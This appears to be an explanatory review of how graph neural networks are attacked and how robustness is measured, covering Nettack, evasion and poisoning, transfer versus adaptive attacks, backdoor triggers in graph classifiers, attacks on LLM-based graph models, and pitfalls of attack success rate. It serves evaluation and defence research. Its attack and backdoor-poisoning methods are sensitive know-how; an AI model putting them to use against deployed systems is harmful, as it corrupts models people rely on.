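# Measuring the adversarial robustness of graph neural networks: attack success rate, clean accuracy and fair comparison

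## How graph neural networks are attacked and tested

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) connected by links (edges). A graph can represent friendships on a social platform, for example, or citations between scientific papers. In most work on robustness, each node also has a list of numbers describing it (its features) and belongs to a class, such as a paper's subject area. People have labelled a few of the nodes, and the model has to predict the classes of the others, which is called node classification. An attacker can make some of those predictions wrong by changing a handful of edges or features. Since 2018, researchers have developed many such attacks, many defences against them, and several ways to measure the damage.

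### One added citation

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that serves as the usual test case, the graph convolutional network or GCN. Each layer of a GCN replaces a node's numbers with a weighted mix of its own and its neighbours', then multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights. The common version has two layers:

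$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $X$ holds the features, one row per node, and $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the learned weights. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns each node's final scores into probabilities over the classes. The matrix $\hat{A}$ records which nodes are linked, including a link from each node to itself, and multiplying by it mixes each node's features with those of its neighbors. For two linked nodes $u$ and $v$ the entry is $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, where $d$ is a node's degree, the number of edges it has. After two layers, a prediction depends only on nodes up to two steps away.

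A toy model that sorts papers into two classes, Neural Networks and Theory, illustrates the weakness. Its vocabulary has six words, three typical of each class. Each paper is represented by a pair of numbers, which are how many neural-network words it uses and how many theory words. The model averages the pairs of a paper and its neighbours once and picks the class with the larger average. Paper P is about neural networks but uses two words of each kind, (2, 2), so its own text doesn't indicate its class. It has citation links to papers A and B, both (2, 1). The average over P, A and B is (2, 1.33), so the model correctly picks Neural Networks.

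Now an attacker adds one link, between P and a theory paper T with the pair (0, 3). The average becomes (1.5, 1.75), and the model's answer changes to Theory even though P's text is the same. The classification margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative exactly when the model is wrong. The added link lowered P's margin from 0.67 to −0.25.

An attacker can also weaken P's classification without touching P. If the toy model averages twice, as a two-layer GCN does, P starts with a margin of 0.56, and a link between A and T cuts it to 0.17, which is not enough to flip P. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of attacks on graphs with node features, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) distinguished direct attacks, which change the target node itself, from influencer attacks, which change only other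 nodes.

Nodes with many neighbours (high-degree nodes) are much harder to flip. If P had eight neighbours like A instead of two, one link to T would leave it with a margin of 0.5, and the attacker would need three such links to flip it. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on real graphs. Across seven attacks on four undefended models, only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets were misclassified, while low-degree nodes were much easier to flip. In the same study, Nettack, an attack devised by Zügner and colleagues, flipped 29.6% of targets on the citation graph Cora by changing a single edge per target. The GCN had classified all of these targets correctly before the attack.

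Averaging over neighbours helps because linked nodes tend to share a class, which is called homophily. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, measures it as the fraction of edges that join nodes of the same class. In the toy graph, the attack lowered that fraction from 1 to 2/3. Attackers work against homophily in much the same way on real data. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, note that attackers add edges more often than they delete them, and that the added edges tend to join nodes with dissimilar features. Where homophily is low before the attack, the ranking of attacks can change. On Squirrel, a graph in which neighbours often differ in class, Ngo and colleagues measured 1.87% for Nettack with one edge and 62.4% for FGA, a simpler attack that flips the edges with the strongest gradient, whereas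 the two attacks were nearly equal on Cora.

### What the attacker may do

Every attack has a budget, the number or share of edges or features that the attacker may change. Zügner and colleagues add up all changed feature entries and edges and require the total to be at most $\Delta$. The link from P to T counts as 1 change. Most later work leaves the features unchanged and counts only edges.

A targeted (or local) attack aims at one chosen node at a time, usually with a budget of a few edges. A global attack makes one set of changes to lower accuracy over the whole test set, with a budget given as a share of all edges. Budgets vary widely. Jin and colleagues allowed one to five edges per node in their targeted tests and up to 25% of all edges in their global ones, or about 1,270 edges on their version of Cora. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues,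 2023) highlights global budgets of 5% and 2.5%, and lets a targeted attacker change as many edges as the node has.

Timing matters too. In an evasion attack the model has already learned its weights from the clean graph, and the attacker changes the graph on which it then makes predictions. In a poisoning attack the changes come first and the model trains on the altered graph, so the weights themselves can go wrong. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, cover both with one formula, here slightly simplified:

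$$\max_{\hat{G}\in\Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G}),\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G'),\,y\big)$$

The attacker searches the permitted graphs $\Phi(G)$ for the graph $\hat{G}$ that maximizes the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far its outputs are from the labels $y$. The model's weights $\theta^*$ come from training on $G'$. The attack is called evasion if $G'$ is the clean graph and poisoning if $G'$ is $\hat{G}$.

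Poisoning is a harder problem than evasion because each candidate change also alters training. It is arguably also the more natural setting. In the standard task, the test nodes are in the graph during training, with only their labels missing, and Zügner and colleagues argue that it is therefore unrealistic to assume the model is fixed before the attack. The choice of setting affects results modestly. For Nettack with one edge, Ngo and colleagues report that an average of 27.76% of targets were misclassified under evasion and 32.48% under poisoning.

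Attackers also differ in how much they know. The victim model is the one whose errors researchers count. An attacker without access to it can train a surrogate model in its place on the same data and use that to work out the changes. Zügner and colleagues used a GCN without the nonlinear step as their surrogate, which makes the effect of each candidate edge quick to compute. Applying a perturbation computed on one model to another is called a transfer attack.

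An adaptive attack, by contrast, uses full knowledge of the victim model, including any defence built into it. For example, the defence Jaccard-GCN deletes links between nodes whose features overlap too little, then runs an ordinary GCN. A transfer attack may use its budget on links that this filter deletes, whereas an adaptive attacker picks only links that will pass it. In the toy graph, the link from P to T might well pass, because the two papers share two theory words.

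### The graphs and the split

Four citation graphs recur in this literature. Three of them, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, are old and small. Kipf and Welling treated the citations in these three graphs as undirected links, and most others have done the same. The fourth, ogbn-arxiv, comes from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of larger datasets with fixed rules for using them.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node |
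|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 |
| Cora, largest connected part | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 1,433 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 |
| CiteSeer, largest connected part | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | 3,703 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128 |

Cora's features record which of 1,433 words occur in a paper. *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019) lists Cora's classes, which are fields of machine learning such as Genetic Algorithms, Rule Learning and Theory. A classifier that always predicted the most common class would be right on 818 of the 2,708 papers, so 30.2% is a more natural baseline for accuracy on this graph than zero. PubMed contains papers on diabetes in three categories, and *HD-GCN* (2023) describes PubMed's features as weighted counts of 500 words. The nodes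 of ogbn-arxiv are computer science preprints, and the model has to predict which of 40 subject areas each belongs to.

Cora and CiteSeer each appear twice in the table because they consist of many disconnected pieces (78 for Cora), and attack papers usually keep only the largest. Readers comparing results need to check which version a paper used, and to avoid confusing Cora with Cora-ML, a different graph whose largest connected part has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Zügner and colleagues and Mujkanovic and colleagues used Cora-ML.

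The three small graphs are also sparse. A node in the connected part of Cora has about four edges on average, compared with 13.7 in ogbn-arxiv. Since low-degree nodes are easy to flip, results from Cora probably overstate how well the attacks work. However, larger graphs are hard to use. On ogbn-arxiv, Ngo and colleagues could complete only three of their seven attacks, on two of their four undefended models, within a 120-hour limit.

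Attack papers usually split a graph's nodes at random, with 10% for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 80% for testing. On the connected part of Cora, that leaves about 1,990 test nodes. Kipf and Welling used an older scheme with 20 training labels per class, 500 validation nodes and 1,000 test nodes. *Open Graph Benchmark* splits ogbn-arxiv by date, with papers up to 2017 for training, those from 2018 for validation and later ones for testing, in the ratio 54/18/28. The choice of split alone changes clean accuracy, the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly without an attack. On ogbn-arxiv, a GCN reaches 71.74% with the split by date and 73.54% with a random split of the same proportions.

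### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Adversarial accuracy, the share of test nodes a model still classifies correctly after an attack, is an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy. If a model scores 70% after an attack, its worst-case accuracy is 70% or lower, because another set of changes within the attacker's budget might have done more damage. Certificates, which are proofs that no permitted change can flip a given prediction, give a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

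Researchers cannot find the worst-case attack by trying every combination of edge changes. The connected part of Cora has 3,086,370 pairs of nodes, so there are that many ways to change one edge and about 4.8 trillion ways to change two. Attacks instead use approximations, such as choosing the best single edge change at each step or following gradients as if edges could be fractional. How close they get to the worst case depends on both the attack and the model.

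Accuracy under a transferred attack is only an upper bound on a defence's worst-case accuracy, so it cannot reliably show which of two defences is more robust. Suppose defence X keeps 70% accuracy and defence Y keeps 60% under the same transferred attack. If X only filters out the kind of edge that this attack adds, its worst-case accuracy could be 40% while Y's is 58%. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale (2021)* warns that transfer attacks can give a false impression of robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues supported this warning when they wrote adaptive attacks for seven popular defences and found every one less robust than its original paper had reported.

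There is still a reasonable case for testing against weaker attackers. Mujkanovic and colleagues grant that a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed to get around a specific defence, because in practice neither side knows the other's method. They tested GNNGuard, a defence that discounts links between dissimilar nodes, and found that an average of 5.01% of targets were misclassified with one edge changed under evasion. This result is useful for judging the risk from an attacker who does not know GNNGuard is in use, but it is very little help in judging the risk from one who does.

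### Nodes that were already wrong

Even with a perfect attack, robustness would be difficult to measure because the models also make mistakes on clean graphs. In tests by Jin and colleagues, an unattacked GCN correctly classified 83.5% of test nodes in Cora, 72.0% in CiteSeer and 87.2% in PubMed. On CiteSeer, it therefore misclassified roughly 470 of about 1,690 test papers.

If the model misclassifies one of those papers both before and after the attack, a researcher can handle it in three ways. The first is to leave it out, because the attack did not cause the error. Zügner and colleagues and Ngo and colleagues did this by choosing only correctly classified targets. The second is to count it as an error, as a plain accuracy figure does. For their targeted tests, Jin and colleagues reported accuracy on test nodes with more than ten edges, without requiring that the model classify them correctly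 before the attack. A third option is to count the paper only if its predicted class changed, even from one wrong class to another. Sun and colleagues wrote in their survey that no work could yet say which attack or defence was best, and attributed this to the variety of goals and data. The variety of counting rules makes comparison harder still, because the same predictions, before and after the same attack, can yield a different figure under each rule. How far the figures diverge depends on how many nodes the model misclassified at the start.

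## What the metrics count and how clean accuracy enters

Almost every measure of attack damage is computed from each test node's true class and the model's predictions before and after the attack. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test nodes correctly on the clean graph. After an attack, each node falls into one of four cells, according to whether the model classified it correctly before the attack and whether it does so afterward.

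| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | $a$ = 560 | $b$ = 240 | 800 |
| Wrong before | $c$ = 20 | $d$ = 180 | 200 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

The attack broke 240 nodes that had been right. It also repaired 20 that had been wrong, which can happen because a changed neighbourhood may push a wrong prediction towards any class, including the correct one. Suppose that 50 of the 180 nodes in cell $d$ moved from one wrong class to another, and call that number $e$. With $N$ for the total number of nodes, the common metrics are:

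| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | $(a+b)/N$ | 80% |
| Adversarial accuracy | $(a+c)/N$ | 58% |
| Misclassification rate | $(b+d)/N$ | 42% |
| Prediction-change rate | $(b+c+e)/N$ | 31% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | $b/(a+b)$ | 30% |
| Relative drop in accuracy (RDA) | $(b-c)/(a+b)$ | 27.5% |
| Absolute drop in accuracy | $(b-c)/N$ | 22 percentage points |

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of initially correctly classified nodes that the model misclassifies after the attack. The prediction-change rate includes every node whose predicted class changed, whether or not the original prediction was correct. RDA is the accuracy lost under attack as a fraction of the model's clean accuracy.

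So the damage from this attack is 22, 27.5, 30, 31 or 42, depending on the metric. The figures differ only because of the bottom row of the first table. If the model had made no mistakes on the clean graph, $c$, $d$ and $e$ would be zero and all five figures would be the same. Each figure applies to a single budget, while some studies summarize a range of budgets.

### The accuracy identity

Write $A$ for clean accuracy, $A'$ for adversarial accuracy, $L$ for ASR and $G$ for the share of initially wrong nodes that become right. Nodes that are right after the attack come from two sources. A share $A$ of all nodes started right, and a fraction $1-L$ of those survived. A share $1-A$ started wrong, and the attack repaired a fraction $G$ of those. Adding the two gives

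$$A' = A(1-L) + (1-A)G$$

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Substituting it into the definition of RDA gives

$$\mathrm{RDA} = \frac{A-A'}{A} = 1-(1-L)-\frac{(1-A)G}{A} = L - G\,\frac{1-A}{A}$$

The last term is never negative, so ASR can never be below RDA on the same nodes. If a paper reports an ASR below its RDA, either it computed the two on different nodes or one of them is wrong. The two are equal when the attack repairs no wrong nodes. Otherwise, for a given repair rate, the gap widens as clean accuracy falls. For example, if the attack repairs 10% of the wrong nodes, the gap is 1.1 percentage points at 90% clean accuracy and 6.7 points at 60%.

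The identity also gives a range for ASR when a paper reports only clean and adversarial accuracy. The range runs from RDA (no repairs) to $(1-A')/A$ (every wrong node repaired), or to 100% if that is lower. With clean accuracy of 80% and adversarial accuracy of 58%, ASR is between 27.5% and 52.5%. If the paper also reports ASR, the reader can solve for $G$.

### How a ranking reverses

Now compare two models on the same 1,000 nodes, and assume for simplicity that the attack repairs nothing.

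| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Broken by the attack | 360 | 120 |
| Right after the attack | 540 | 480 |
| ASR | 40% | 20% |
| Absolute drop | 36 points | 12 points |
| Adversarial accuracy | 54% | 48% |

Model 1 is twice as vulnerable as model 2 by ASR, but it has the higher adversarial accuracy. With these clean accuracies and an ASR of 20% for model 2, the two metrics rank the models differently whenever model 1's ASR is between 20% and 46.7%.

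Without repairs, RDA equals ASR, so it doesn't resolve the comparison. Repairs can change the result, because model 2 has 400 misclassified nodes that the attack could repair and model 1 has only 100. If the attack repaired 20% of each model's misclassified nodes, both models would end with 560 nodes classified correctly.

Which ranking to use depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model to run under attack mostly cares how many answers will be right, and should pick model 1. Someone studying how much harm the attack adds will find ASR or RDA more useful. But measures of loss can mislead on their own. For example, a classifier that gives every paper in Cora the most common class has an ASR, RDA, absolute drop and prediction-change rate of zero, because no change to the edges affects it. Yet it is wrong on 69.8% of the papers, with or without an attack.

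Clean accuracy causes much less trouble in comparisons between attacks on a single model. Every attack starts from the same correctly and incorrectly classified nodes, so ASR ranks the attacks by $b$ and adversarial accuracy ranks them by $b-c$. The rankings can differ only if one attack repairs more nodes than another. The serious problems arise in comparisons between models, including those between a defended and an undefended model.

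Under poisoning, "before" and "after" refer to two separately trained models, and even two training runs on the same clean graph can disagree about some nodes. Suppose a second clean run misclassifies 20 of the 800 nodes that the first run classified correctly, but correctly classifies 20 of the 200 that the first run got wrong. Accuracy is unchanged and RDA is zero, but ASR is 2.5% without any attack. A researcher who reports ASR under poisoning therefore needs to retrain on the clean graph as a control.

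### The case for counting only correct nodes

Counting only the nodes that a model classified correctly before the attack keeps the model's own mistakes out of the attacker's score. If an attack changed nothing, model 2 would still have a misclassification rate of 40%, but the attack's ASR would be zero, as it should be. The restriction also means that researchers get the same result whether they count changed predictions or errors, because any change to a correct prediction is an error.

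*S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule and computes ASR only over targets that the victim model classified correctly on the clean graph. It attacks three GraphLLMs, which are models that combine a graph's links and texts with a large language model. The attacker has no access to the victim model and tries to change the target's prediction to any other class. In one setting, the attacker rewrites the target's text and adds or removes up to two of the target's links. In the other, it injects one new node with up to two links.

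This works well for comparing attacks. On Cora, with attackers allowed to change text and links, S-GAP reached an ASR of 44.95% against a GraphLLM called LLaGA, compared with 38.28% for Nettack. The percentages for LLaGA all fit a set of 465 targets, so S-GAP probably succeeded on 209 papers and Nettack on 178 from the same set.

When ASRs are small, a small gain in percentage points can be a large relative gain. On another victim, RGLM, when the attacker could only inject a node, the best earlier attack had an ASR of 1.68% and S-GAP had 3.15%. That is a gain of 1.47 percentage points, or 88% in relative terms, and it apparently means that S-GAP succeeded on 15 papers instead of 8. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 7.02% over the strongest earlier attacks, which is a difference in percentage points (the average of 12.78 for modification and 1.25 for injection).

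### The case against it

The drawback is that each model is then tested on a different set of nodes, and a less accurate model may be tested on an easier set. Model 1 had 360 nodes that the attack could break. Suppose a defence makes it misclassify 300 of those on the clean graph and changes nothing else. Clean accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. The attack now breaks only 60 of 600 nodes, so ASR falls from 40% to 10%. ASR falls only because the model already misclassifies those 300 nodes before the attack. It still classifies 540 nodes correctly after the attack, and no node is safer than before.

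Real defences are unlikely to be designed this way, but the same effect can arise by accident. Any change that lowers a model's clean accuracy will probably make it misclassify many of the nodes with small margins first. Those nodes are also the easiest to flip, so ASR will look better.

The Cora percentages reported by Li and colleagues fit 465 targets for LLaGA, 476 for RGLM and 410 for TEA-GLM, so each model seems to have its own set. Metattack, an older attack, had an ASR of 10.71% against RGLM and 9.76% against TEA-GLM when it could modify existing nodes. By that measure, TEA-GLM is slightly more robust. These rates correspond to 51 of 476 papers for RGLM and 40 of 410 for TEA-GLM. If both models started from the same pool of test papers, RGLM still classified 425 correctly after the attack and TEA-GLM only 370, not counting any misclassified papers that the attack happened to correct.

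One compromise is to divide the number of newly broken nodes by the number of all nodes, which gives $b/N$, or $A \times L$, and comes to 24% in the first example. This uses the same denominator for every model and doesn't count earlier mistakes as attack successes. However, it also doesn't penalize a model for those mistakes, so the classifier that always gives the same answer would again get a perfect score of zero. No single figure avoids the problem, but ASR is informative when clean accuracy is reported with it, because the two together nearly determine adversarial accuracy if repairs are rare.

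### Scoring the nodes that every model gets right

One remedy is to compare models only on the nodes that all of them classify correctly before the attack. Suppose the 600 nodes that model 2 classifies correctly are all among model 1's 900. Model 2's ASR on this common set is still 20%. Model 1's ASR depends on how many of its 360 broken nodes are in the set. At most 300 can be outside it, so between 60 and 360 are inside, and the ASR could be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

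The remedy can therefore reverse the ranking by ASR or confirm it. If 270 of model 1's losses were among the 300 nodes that model 2 never classified correctly, only 90 would be in the common set. Model 1's ASR there would be 15%, making it the more robust model on those nodes. Its overall ASR of 40% would then mostly reflect the extra, harder nodes it had classified correctly. Readers need the predictions for each node to tell which case holds, because published averages don't show this.

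Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) on the nodes that both models classify correctly seems the fairest way to test which model is harder to break where both work, but it leaves out the nodes that give the more accurate model its advantage. The remaining nodes are probably biased towards large margins, so the ASRs will tend to understate how vulnerable the models are on the whole graph.

The result also depends on which models are compared. Suppose models X and Y both classify the same 600 nodes correctly, and the attack succeeds on 120 of them against X (20%) and 150 against Y (25%). Adding a weak model Z leaves only 300 nodes that all three classify correctly. If the attack succeeds on 60 of those against X and 30 against Y, the ASRs become 20% and 10%, so Y now ranks as more robust than X although neither model has changed.

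The common set can also become small. If five models each had a clean accuracy of 80% and made their mistakes independently, all five would be right on only 33% of the nodes. Real models trained on the same graph tend to share some mistakes, so the loss should be smaller. But one very poor model can still ruin the comparison. Including the classifier that always predicts Cora's most common class would restrict the set to papers from that class. ASR on common nodes is therefore a poor replacement for each model's accuracy on all nodes, but a useful addition to it if the researcher also reports the size of the set.

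### What the early surveys defined

Two surveys that tried to organize the metrics leave several of these choices open. Sun and colleagues call ASR the most frequently used measure of an attack's performance and define it as the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of attacks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) give the same formula in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*. The formula doesn't specify whether an attack on an already misclassified node should be counted, or what success would mean for such a node.

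In the first example, suppose the attacker targeted all 1,000 nodes. The formula gives 24% if success means turning a right prediction into a wrong one, 31% if it means changing the prediction, and 42% if it means that the node ends up wrong. Leaving out the nodes that were wrong at the start gives 30%. Both surveys do include this restriction for a different metric, the average confidence difference, which they define as the mean change in classification margin over nodes that were right before the attack.

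Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GraphAttacker*, use the same open definition of ASR, dividing successfully attacked instances by attacked instances. They took the results of competing attacks from the original papers where they could, and ran their own experiments only for the missing ones. On Cora, they report an ASR against a GCN of 98.41% for their own attack and 97.64% for IG-JSMA, with uncertainties of about 1.6 points each. If the figures in such a table come from models with different clean accuracies, or from papers with different counting rules, a gap of 0.77 points isn't enough to tell which attack is stronger.

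Other metrics share a name across the two surveys but differ in content:

- Both define "attack deterioration" as the share of clean accuracy lost, which is RDA. But Chen and colleagues compute it only over nodes that the attack can theoretically affect, which for a two-layer GCN are those within two steps of a change. If an attack can reach 200 of 1,000 nodes and lowers the number right among them from 160 to 80, RDA is 50% on those nodes. If the model had 800 nodes right overall, it is only 10% on the whole set.
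- "Robustness merit" is a model's accuracy after the attack minus its own accuracy before it in the survey by Chen and colleagues, and minus a plain GCN's accuracy after the attack in the survey by Sun and colleagues. Both took the metric from *Power up!* (2019), a paper on a defence. If a defended model falls from 80% to 70% and a plain GCN falls from 84% to 60%, the defence's merit is −10 points by one definition and +10 by the other.
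- Sun and colleagues give the classification margin its usual sign, but Chen and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a positive margin means that the node is misclassified.

The average defence rate compares ASR with and without a defence. Chen and colleagues' printed formula divides the ASR with the defence by the ASR without it and subtracts 1, so a defence that halves ASR scores −0.5, although they write that higher values are better. The metric also has the same weakness as ASR. The perverse defence described above, which only made the model misclassify 300 breakable nodes on the clean graph, would score −0.75 and appear to prevent three quarters of successful attacks.

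### Changes from the model's own prediction

Recent papers often define their metrics more explicitly, but they haven't converged on one definition. In *ATEX-CF*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain a model's prediction for a node by searching for a small set of edge changes that alters it. They report a "misclassification rate" and describe it as consistent with the ASR used in attack papers. But their formula compares the new prediction with the model's original prediction, not with the true class, so it measures how often predictions change.

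That is a reasonable choice for explaining a model, since users may want to know why it gave an answer whether or not the answer was right, but it is less suitable for measuring damage. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model wrongly assigns a paper to theoretical mathematics, and adding a link to an award-winning AI paper corrects the mistake. Under their formula, this correction would raise the misclassification rate.

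With a limit of five edge changes per node on Cora, their method changed a GCN's prediction for 72% of targets, and Nettack did so for 53%. They had adapted Nettack to the same goal of changing the original prediction, so the two figures are comparable. Comparing them with an ASR from another paper is harder. If the GCN had been right on 83.5% of the targets, which is the clean accuracy that Jin and colleagues measured on Cora, a prediction-change rate of 72% would fit any ASR from 66% to 86%. The share of targets that were wrong after the attack would then be anywhere from 55.5% to 88.5%.

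The prediction-change rate is a weighted average of ASR, with weight $A$, and the share of initially misclassified nodes whose predictions changed, with weight $1-A$. It is above ASR if the misclassified nodes change more readily than the correctly classified ones, which may happen when the model had low confidence in many of its mistakes. If the model had high confidence in them, the rate will be below ASR.

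The choice of denominator causes a similar problem for measures of how much an attack changes the graph. Both surveys define the average number of modified links as all modified links divided by all attacks. Zhang and colleagues instead average the number of changes only over nodes whose prediction they managed to change, because a failed search yields no explanation to measure. A method that succeeds only on easy nodes can then look more efficient than it is. In one of their tests on Cora, they weighted each added edge 20 times as heavily as each deleted edge and capped the weighted total at 20. Compared with equal weighting, the share of predictions changed fell from 70% to 54%, and the average number of changes fell from 1.78 to 1.42. The method had not become more efficient, and the average probably fell partly because harder nodes dropped out of it.

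### Attack success in backdoor studies

Sun and colleagues list backdoor attacks under the same ASR formula as the other attacks, but backdoor studies measure a different quantity. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in some of the training data. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger, in which case it outputs a label the attacker chose, called the target label.

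Sun and Dai (2025), in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, attack models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, instead of single nodes. Their trigger is a type of node that has little importance in graphs outside the target class. They take some training graphs that already have the target label, replace one or more randomly chosen nodes in each with the trigger node, and leave the labels unchanged. They define ASR as the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label.

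They report attack success rate (ASR) together with the clean accuracy drop, which is the accuracy of a normally trained model minus that of the backdoored model, both measured on inputs without the trigger. NCI1, one of their datasets, contains 4,110 chemical compounds in two classes of almost equal size. When they poisoned 7% of its training graphs, ASR was 99.88% and clean accuracy fell by 0.29 percentage points, from 64.60% to 64.31%.

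A backdoor attacker wants this drop to be near zero because a drop could reveal the backdoor, whereas an ordinary attacker wants a large absolute drop in accuracy. In several of Sun and Dai's tests, the drop was slightly negative, meaning that the backdoored model was more accurate than the clean one. They put this down to randomness in training. The largest negative value in the tests that varied the poisoning rate was −0.64 points, on a dataset of 306 graphs. About 61 of those were for testing, so the result on a single graph changed accuracy by 1.6 points in any one run.

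In a backdoor study, the ASR formula also counts a correct prediction as a success if the triggered graph truly belongs to the target class. If someone put the trigger into every test graph in NCI1 and the model gave all of them the target label, ASR would be 100%, even though about half of those labels would be correct.

A model with no backdoor can have an ASR well above zero if the test inputs include graphs that already belong to the target class. In the AIDS dataset, 400 of 2,000 graphs belong to the target class, so a clean model with 97.85% accuracy would assign roughly 20% of all graphs to it. Sun and Dai report an ASR of 19.64% on this dataset for an earlier backdoor attack that they use as a baseline. That attack may have had no effect if the triggered inputs were a cross-section of the test set, but it changed the label of almost a fifth of them if they came only from the other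 class. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by excluding inputs whose true class is the target and reporting how often a clean model gives the target label to the same triggered inputs.

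## Nettack (2018): scoring a few chosen nodes

Many later studies of targeted attacks copied the way Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack. In each trial, they attacked 40 nodes that a model had classified correctly on the clean graph, then trained a new model on the attacked graph and checked whether it still classified the target correctly. Some mistakes the new model would have made without the attack still count toward the score, because a different model was used to choose the targets.

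### How Nettack chooses its changes

Nettack looks for changes that raise the score of some wrong class above that of the target's true class. Retraining a GCN for every candidate change would take far too long, so the attacker trains one surrogate on the clean graph and keeps its weights fixed. Because this surrogate is a GCN without the ReLU step, its two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores become $\hat{A}^2XW$. For a target $v_0$ with original class $c_0$, Nettack tries to maximize

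$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max_{c\neq c_0}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c}-[\hat{A}^2XW]_{v_0c_0}$$

This is the surrogate's classification margin with the sign reversed, so a positive value means that the surrogate misclassifies the target.

At each step, Nettack computes the value of $\mathcal{L}_s$ that would follow from each permitted change, which can be adding or deleting one edge or switching one feature on or off. It makes the change with the highest value and starts again from the altered graph. The toy model from the first section has no ReLU step, so it can serve as its own surrogate. These are the scores of some possible first changes against paper P:

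| Change | P's margin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Delete the link between P and A | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Add the third theory word to P | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Add a link between P and T | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Nettack would add the link to T and then keep making changes until it had used its whole budget, even though P is already misclassified. The extra changes push the margin further below zero, which presumably helps the attack still work after the model is retrained.

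Changing an edge leaves $XW$ unchanged and affects the target only through one row of $\hat{A}^2$. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time. Once the competing class is fixed, the loss is linear in the features, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing a feature. The gradient often doesn't give the exact effect of changing an edge. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true changes in loss, some had the wrong sign.

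Two further rules are meant to keep the changes inconspicuous. A statistical test rejects edge changes that would noticeably alter the graph's degree distribution, and Nettack may add a word to a paper only if it tends to occur with the words already there. Without the second rule, the attack on Cora-ML added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks.

The budget is the target's degree plus two. Paper P has two links, so the attacker can make four changes, while a node with 100 links allows 102. Zügner and colleagues chose this rule because the predicted class of a high-degree node is harder to change. The budget is generous, since without other constraints the attacker could delete all the target's links and still add two new ones.

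### Forty targets and ten retrainings

The evaluation covered Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. It went as follows:

1. Split the nodes at random in the usual 10/10/80 proportions and train the surrogate.
2. Among the test nodes that the surrogate classifies correctly, choose the 10 with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest margin and 20 others at random.
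3. Attack each target separately, which produces one altered graph per target.
4. Train the victim model from scratch on each altered graph ten times, and record the target's margin and whether the model classifies it correctly.
5. Repeat all this for five random splits.

That makes 200 targets and 2,000 training runs for each combination of attack, victim model and graph. Zügner and colleagues plotted the margin of every target and summarized the results as the share of targets still correct. For a GCN the shares were:

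| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Gradient attack | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random links to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, changing only neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |

In the last row, the attacker could alter only five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. The direct attack also worked on other kinds of model. On Cora-ML, a Column Network, which is another neural network for graphs, classified 17% of targets correctly after the attack. DeepWalk, which uses only the links, classified 2% correctly.

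The original paper appears to have swapped the unattacked results for those two models. Its table shows DeepWalk classifying 63% of the PolBlogs targets correctly on the clean graph and 91% after the attack through neighbours, which would mean the attack improved accuracy. The poster that Zügner and colleagues made for the same conference gives DeepWalk's clean figure as 92%, which is much more plausible.

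Margins add information that the share of correctly classified targets leaves out. Two attacks that each flip 30 of 40 targets get the same share, but one may push the flipped nodes' margins barely below zero while the other pushes them far below it. Margins also show how close the remaining targets came to flipping. But the average margin can fall a long way without any prediction changing, so it can't replace the share.

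Because the attack budget grows with a target's degree, having many neighbours gives a node almost no protection. After the attack, models correctly classified only 0.3% of targets with one to five links and 5% of those with more than 100. An ASR measured with a budget of degree plus two therefore isn't comparable with one measured with a budget of one edge, even for the same attack and model.

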